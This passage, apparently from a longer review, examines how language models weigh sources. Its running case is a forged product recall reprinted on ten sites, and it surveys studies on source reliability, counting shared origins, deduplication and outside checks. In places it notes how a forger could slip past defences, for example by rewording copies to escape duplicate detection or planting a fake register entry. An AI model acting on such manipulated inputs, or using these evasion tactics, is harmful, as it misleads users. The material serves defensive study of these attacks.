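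Training a model to separate fiction from fact would not help with the recall either, because nothing about the release marks it as fiction. Even a model that sorted texts perfectly by genre would class it as news. A joke can also get past this check if its author denies that it is one. According to Futurism, the chatbots sometimes noted that the hot dog post might not be serious. The journalist then added "this is not satire", after which they seemed to treat it as serious.

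Questioning a premise also makes an answer less useful when the premise is true. If a company did recall a product, someone who asks why wants the reason, not a discussion of whether the recall happened.

### Learning which sources have been reliable

A model might also learn from past experience which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that ordinary training can teach a model to do this. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Some training texts were definitions that linked a string to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about these people, such as what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the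 answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions without any questions and then tested it. Its answers fitted a new definition more often if the definition carried the reliable tag. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. Relying more on definitions with one tag did not improve its predictions during this second stage, so it must have learned to do this in the first.

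Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn without training designed for that purpose. One possible explanation is that after the first stage, an update that stores a reliable definition also moves the answers to related questions in the same direction. The researchers measured this alignment but can't explain its cause. The effect was small, and they found it only in artificial data.

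A good reputation can also help a falsehood spread. In one variant, the researchers let each tag break its usual pattern for 5% of the people. The model then relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false ones. In the kitchen scale example, some of the ten websites may have reported many real recalls correctly by reprinting genuine press releases. A model that had learned to treat those sites as reliable would be more likely to accept the forged one.

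When asked directly which person a string stood for, the model used definitions with a new tag, which marked an unknown source, even more than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two training stages.

"Reliable" in this experiment meant only that a source was consistent with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to treat common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories as reliable in the same way, because enough other text seems to support them.

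Recent models differ widely in how they use a source's record when the prompt includes one. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources may disagree. In one test, two sources gave opposite reports. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. The table shows results for six models, with effects in percentage points:

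| Model | Identifies the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate instead of shared evidence | Correct when a trusted record gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 96.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 98.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 99.7% |
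| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100% |

A source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss. If nothing else distinguishes the reports, a model that has to choose should therefore always follow the better source. GPT-6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-27B could almost always identify the better source, but swapping the records had no overall effect on its choices.

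A different prompt can close part of this gap. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Organizing the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The same changes hardly affected how a smaller Qwen model used the records.

A track record helps less with the recall, because no source disagrees with the ten pages, so it can only affect how far the model trusts them. Well-known names don't necessarily increase that trust. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the false claims, compared with 90% when the outlets were invented. Perhaps the identical wording from three rival agencies made the reports look suspicious. When the reports used different words, the famous names made almost no difference, so a forger could avoid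 the drop in acceptance by rewording the release.

### Tracing claims to their origins

Journalists treat ten reprints of a press release as one source. To do the same, a model first has to find out that they are reprints, and the pages may not contain that information.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for a simple case. Two reports say that something happened. Each is right with probability p, and before the reports the event was as likely as not. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the event happened is p. If the reports are independent, it is

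p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.7, this gives 70% for a copy and about 84.5% for an independent report. The two reports can have the same text in either case, so someone who sees only the text has to give the same answer for both. That answer will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one case or the other.

Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the question beyond what the earlier reports contain. The name comes from Sybil attacks in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. In symbols, the condition is I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where Θ is the fact in question, Z the new report, R the earlier reports, and I the information that Z adds about Θ. The condition doesn't depend on wording, so a completely rewritten article can still be a Sybil.

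Bara also tested the idea with a small language model that read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. A simple program combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate from one memo, the range did so 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the program treated them as independent and made the range too narrow, so it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. For a program that accounted for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85 and 94%. When each of 16 estimates came from a different memo, the two programs did equally well.

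Similar wording was a poor substitute for knowing where the reports came from. Bara tried a program that grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of memos shifted it by only 0.04.

A model that can tell that two reports share an origin may still treat them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with publications from medical trials. In one case, the STRIVE trial had found that the drug erenumab reduced migraines. One later paper reanalysed STRIVE, and another reported a separate trial. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts when asked which paper was independent. But in five separate conversations where it was asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the reanalysis as independent confirmation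 every time. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

Telling GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none for two further treatments, and the model still gave credit to the separate trials. Other models had mixed results. The study covers only a few treatments, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of a shared origin can also depend on how the evidence is arranged. For GPT-6 Sol, a shared origin made almost no difference in the design used for the table, but it changed the model's choices by 42 points in a simpler comparison, where two speakers relied on either the same record or separate ones.

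A pipeline can avoid relying on the model's judgment by removing copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues first used a program that compared wording. It caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the articles rewritten by a language model. They then treated a report as a copy if less than 40% of its names, numbers and other details were absent from an earlier one. This caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

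The table shows how often phi4 accepted false claims in the experiment with real news articles, with and without both checks:

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per detected origin |
|---|---|---|
| Copied articles | 57% | 9% |
| Rewritten articles | 67% | 14% |
| Rewritten articles with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources working together | 62% | 61% |

The figure for copied articles overstates how well the wording check works, because the researchers had used the same check to find those copies. Removing copies also lowered phi4's acceptance rate for true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's rate fell by ten points, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

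The invented recall could still get through. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add names and figures that weren't in it. The check on details recognized only 17% of reports that human writers had based on a shared source, so it might well treat several of the ten pages as having separate origins.

Suppose, however, that the tracing works and shows the chatbot that all ten pages come from one release. Given a note that the reports shared a source and the option of answering "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer to every false claim. That would be a good answer to give the scale's owner, especially if the chatbot explained why. But a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually accepted a single report, would probably still accept the claim of a recall.

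Counting origins has a more basic limitation here, because a real recall would also begin with one press release. A rule that requires two independent origins would reject both the real recall and the false one, which differ in who issued the release. In a simulated news stream where half of the true claims had one origin, Metales and colleagues found that such a rule accepted only 50% of true claims. It also accepted 57% of copied falsehoods, because a copy that the detection program misses counts as a second origin. If the program detects each copy with a probability of 92%, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

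Counting each source once can also discard information. Three engineers who separately test the same scale share a source, but each can correct the others' mistakes. This is why most of the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less accurate when told to count each source once in cases where reports from the same source erred independently. The exception, GPT-6 Luna, followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 such cases and became slightly more accurate, because its original answers had been further off.

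Bara points out that records of origin can be incomplete or false. Two documents with no recorded connection may depend on the same unrecorded source, and people who want to appear independent have a reason to hide what they share. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial plants, therefore bases trust on the channel through which information arrives. It recommends that the surrounding software distinguish trusted plant data from retrieved documents, users' statements and the model's own unsupported claims. Such a system would treat the forged release as a page from the web, however official it looked.

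### Checking the world

The owner of the scale could put a one-kilogram weight on it. If the fault described in the release is real and affects this scale, the scale will read about 1,050 grams. A reading of 1,000 grams would show that this scale works at that weight, but the company might still have recalled others. To check whether there was a recall, the chatbot could consult an official register, or the user could call the company on a number that did not come from the release.

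Some checks are worth much more than others. Their value can be expressed as expected information gain:

gain = H(current belief) − expected H(belief after the check)

where H measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 for a belief held with 50% confidence and 0 for certainty. Suppose the chatbot is 50% confident that there was a recall. Reading another copy of the release would gain it nothing. Suppose also that the register lists 95% of real recalls, and that a false recall has a 1% chance of being on it. Consulting the register would then gain about 0.8 bits, which removes most of the uncertainty.

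Igoe and colleagues used this measure to choose biological experiments. They trained one model to estimate probabilities from real experimental outcomes and another to predict the results of possible experiments. A program then used both models to compare experiments. The first experiments it chose gained 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 bits when the researchers simply asked a model to choose. Without the program, the model trained on real outcomes chose no better than the others, so that training helped only when the program used the resulting probabilities.

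The benefit of this training carried over only partly to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities still had roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at telling which hypotheses were likely to be true. A model that has learned how far to trust one kind of measurement may therefore need to train on new outcomes before it can judge another kind.

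Models can usually use a decisive record once they have one. In the last column of Zhang and colleagues' table, all six models answered almost perfectly when a trusted record gave the answer, although their results had differed widely without one. The smallest models in the study failed even with the record. The task was easier than real research because the prompt identified the record as trustworthy, whereas the chatbot would have to find the register and establish that it was genuine.

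A model can often test claims about software directly. If a press release said that an update to a program deletes files, a model with access to a test computer could install the update and check whether any files disappear. A single test could still miss some faults, such as one that appears only on a certain date.

Tools and records can also be wrong or forged. Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopted a calculator's wrong answer, even when they could recognize the mistake. In the example above, the register was strong evidence because false recalls rarely appeared on it. But the competitor might build a fake register or insert an entry in the real one. If the competitor could add entries at will, a listing would be no evidence of a recall.

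Outside checks thus offer the best chance of exposing the invented recall, as long as the competitor doesn't control them. But they take time and money, and some events leave nothing to measure. If the release had claimed that the company's director made an insulting remark at a private dinner, the chatbot might have had no check to run.

### Mathematics without observation

In mathematics, a computer can settle many claims without observing anything. A proof checker is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who published the proof or how many copies exist, so the checker would reject a faulty proof even if ten websites had published it.

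This check compares statements only with other statements, but it doesn't share the weakness of the forged folder about the footbridge, to which a forger can add a memo. Anyone who submits a proof has to use the axioms and rules already built into the checker. If those axioms are consistent, the false theorems in *BrokenMath* have no valid proof.

A proof checker can still mislead someone if the formal statement doesn't mean what they think it does, if someone has added an unwanted axiom, or if the checker has a bug. People can inspect all three. But no set of accepted axioms implies that a company did or did not recall a kitchen scale, so a proof checker can't replace the register.

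### Whether text has contact with the world

These remedies assume that better contact with the world would improve what a model accepts. Philosophers disagree about whether a system trained on text has any contact with the world, and about whether such contact is the right standard.

One view treats text as testimony. Most people know the capitals of distant countries only from what others have told them or written down. A language model could be in a similar position, since events in the world led people to make observations, the observations led them to write, and their writing shaped the model's weights. Bara describes the start of this chain as Θ → E → Y, where Θ is the state of the world, E the evidence and Y the reports based on it. The reports can never contain more information about the world than the evidence does:

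I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

Bara also treats a model's weights as possible evidence about the world. A model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct an error in it using what it learned in training. Bara used invented companies in the experiments to prevent this.

The testimony view explains why a model can be right about Paris and wrong about the recall. Many texts about Paris go back to people who had been there. The story of the recall goes back to a competitor who would have written the same press release whatever the company had done. A model's contact with the world therefore varies from claim to claim.

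An opponent could object that something can carry information about the world without having beliefs about it. Tree rings contain information about past rainfall, but a tree doesn't believe that 1976 was dry. So the testimony view also requires the model to use its information in the right way, for example by revising a claim when it learns that the source was a fraud.

Inferentialism, a rival view developed by Robert Brandom, rejects the standard of correspondence. It holds that words get their meaning from the inferences people draw with them and from the norms that govern their use. Understanding "recall", for instance, includes knowing that owners of the recalled product should stop using it. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that this theory suits language models better than one that explains meaning through the conditions under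 which sentences are true.

Arai and Tsugawa start from the claim that truth for a language model is relative to its training data, so the model produces sentences regardless of whether they match the world. If meaning consisted of truth conditions, the model's sentences would be meaningless, which Arai and Tsugawa find implausible. They therefore reject truth-conditional meaning for these models and propose that truth is a kind of consensus, which arises as models interact with people and as people rate the models' answers. They acknowledge that inferentialism doesn't perfectly fit the way models process language, and that their claims need more evidence.

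The first step of this argument is open to question, since a sentence might get its truth conditions from the language community even if the model that wrote it never checked them. The invented recall also creates a problem for a consensus theory of truth. Ten pages state that the recall happened and nobody denies it, yet the company recalled nothing. A defender could reply that the consensus isn't genuine, because the company would object as soon as it noticed. But the company would object because there was no recall, and that fact doesn't depend on the consensus.

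An inferentialist could also accept measurements and company records as reasons that people give and ask for. Both sides would then tell the chatbot to consult the register, so their dispute would be mostly about what "true" means. A theory of how words get their meaning doesn't settle which claims a model should accept.

Most of the remedies are coherentist, but with better inputs. Questioning premises, recognizing fiction and learning which sources agree with other text all compare statements with other statements. Relying on stored knowledge does too, even if a method such as JuICE treats that knowledge as fixed, much as Huntsman fixed certain claims in advance. Judging a report by its source's reliability resembles BonJour's account of how a person justifies believing there is a red book on the desk. Tracing reports to their origins corrects the number of reports but doesn't show whether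 the person who made the original report observed anything.

Measurement is the clearest foundationalist remedy, because the weight on the scale supports the reading, not another document. Interpreting the reading still requires other beliefs, such as that the weight is one kilogram, so Haack's crossword may describe the case better than pure foundationalism. A proof checker is foundationalist in a different sense, since it starts from axioms instead of experiences. An entry in an official register is testimony, like the press release, and is better evidence only if the people who keep the register have checked with the company.
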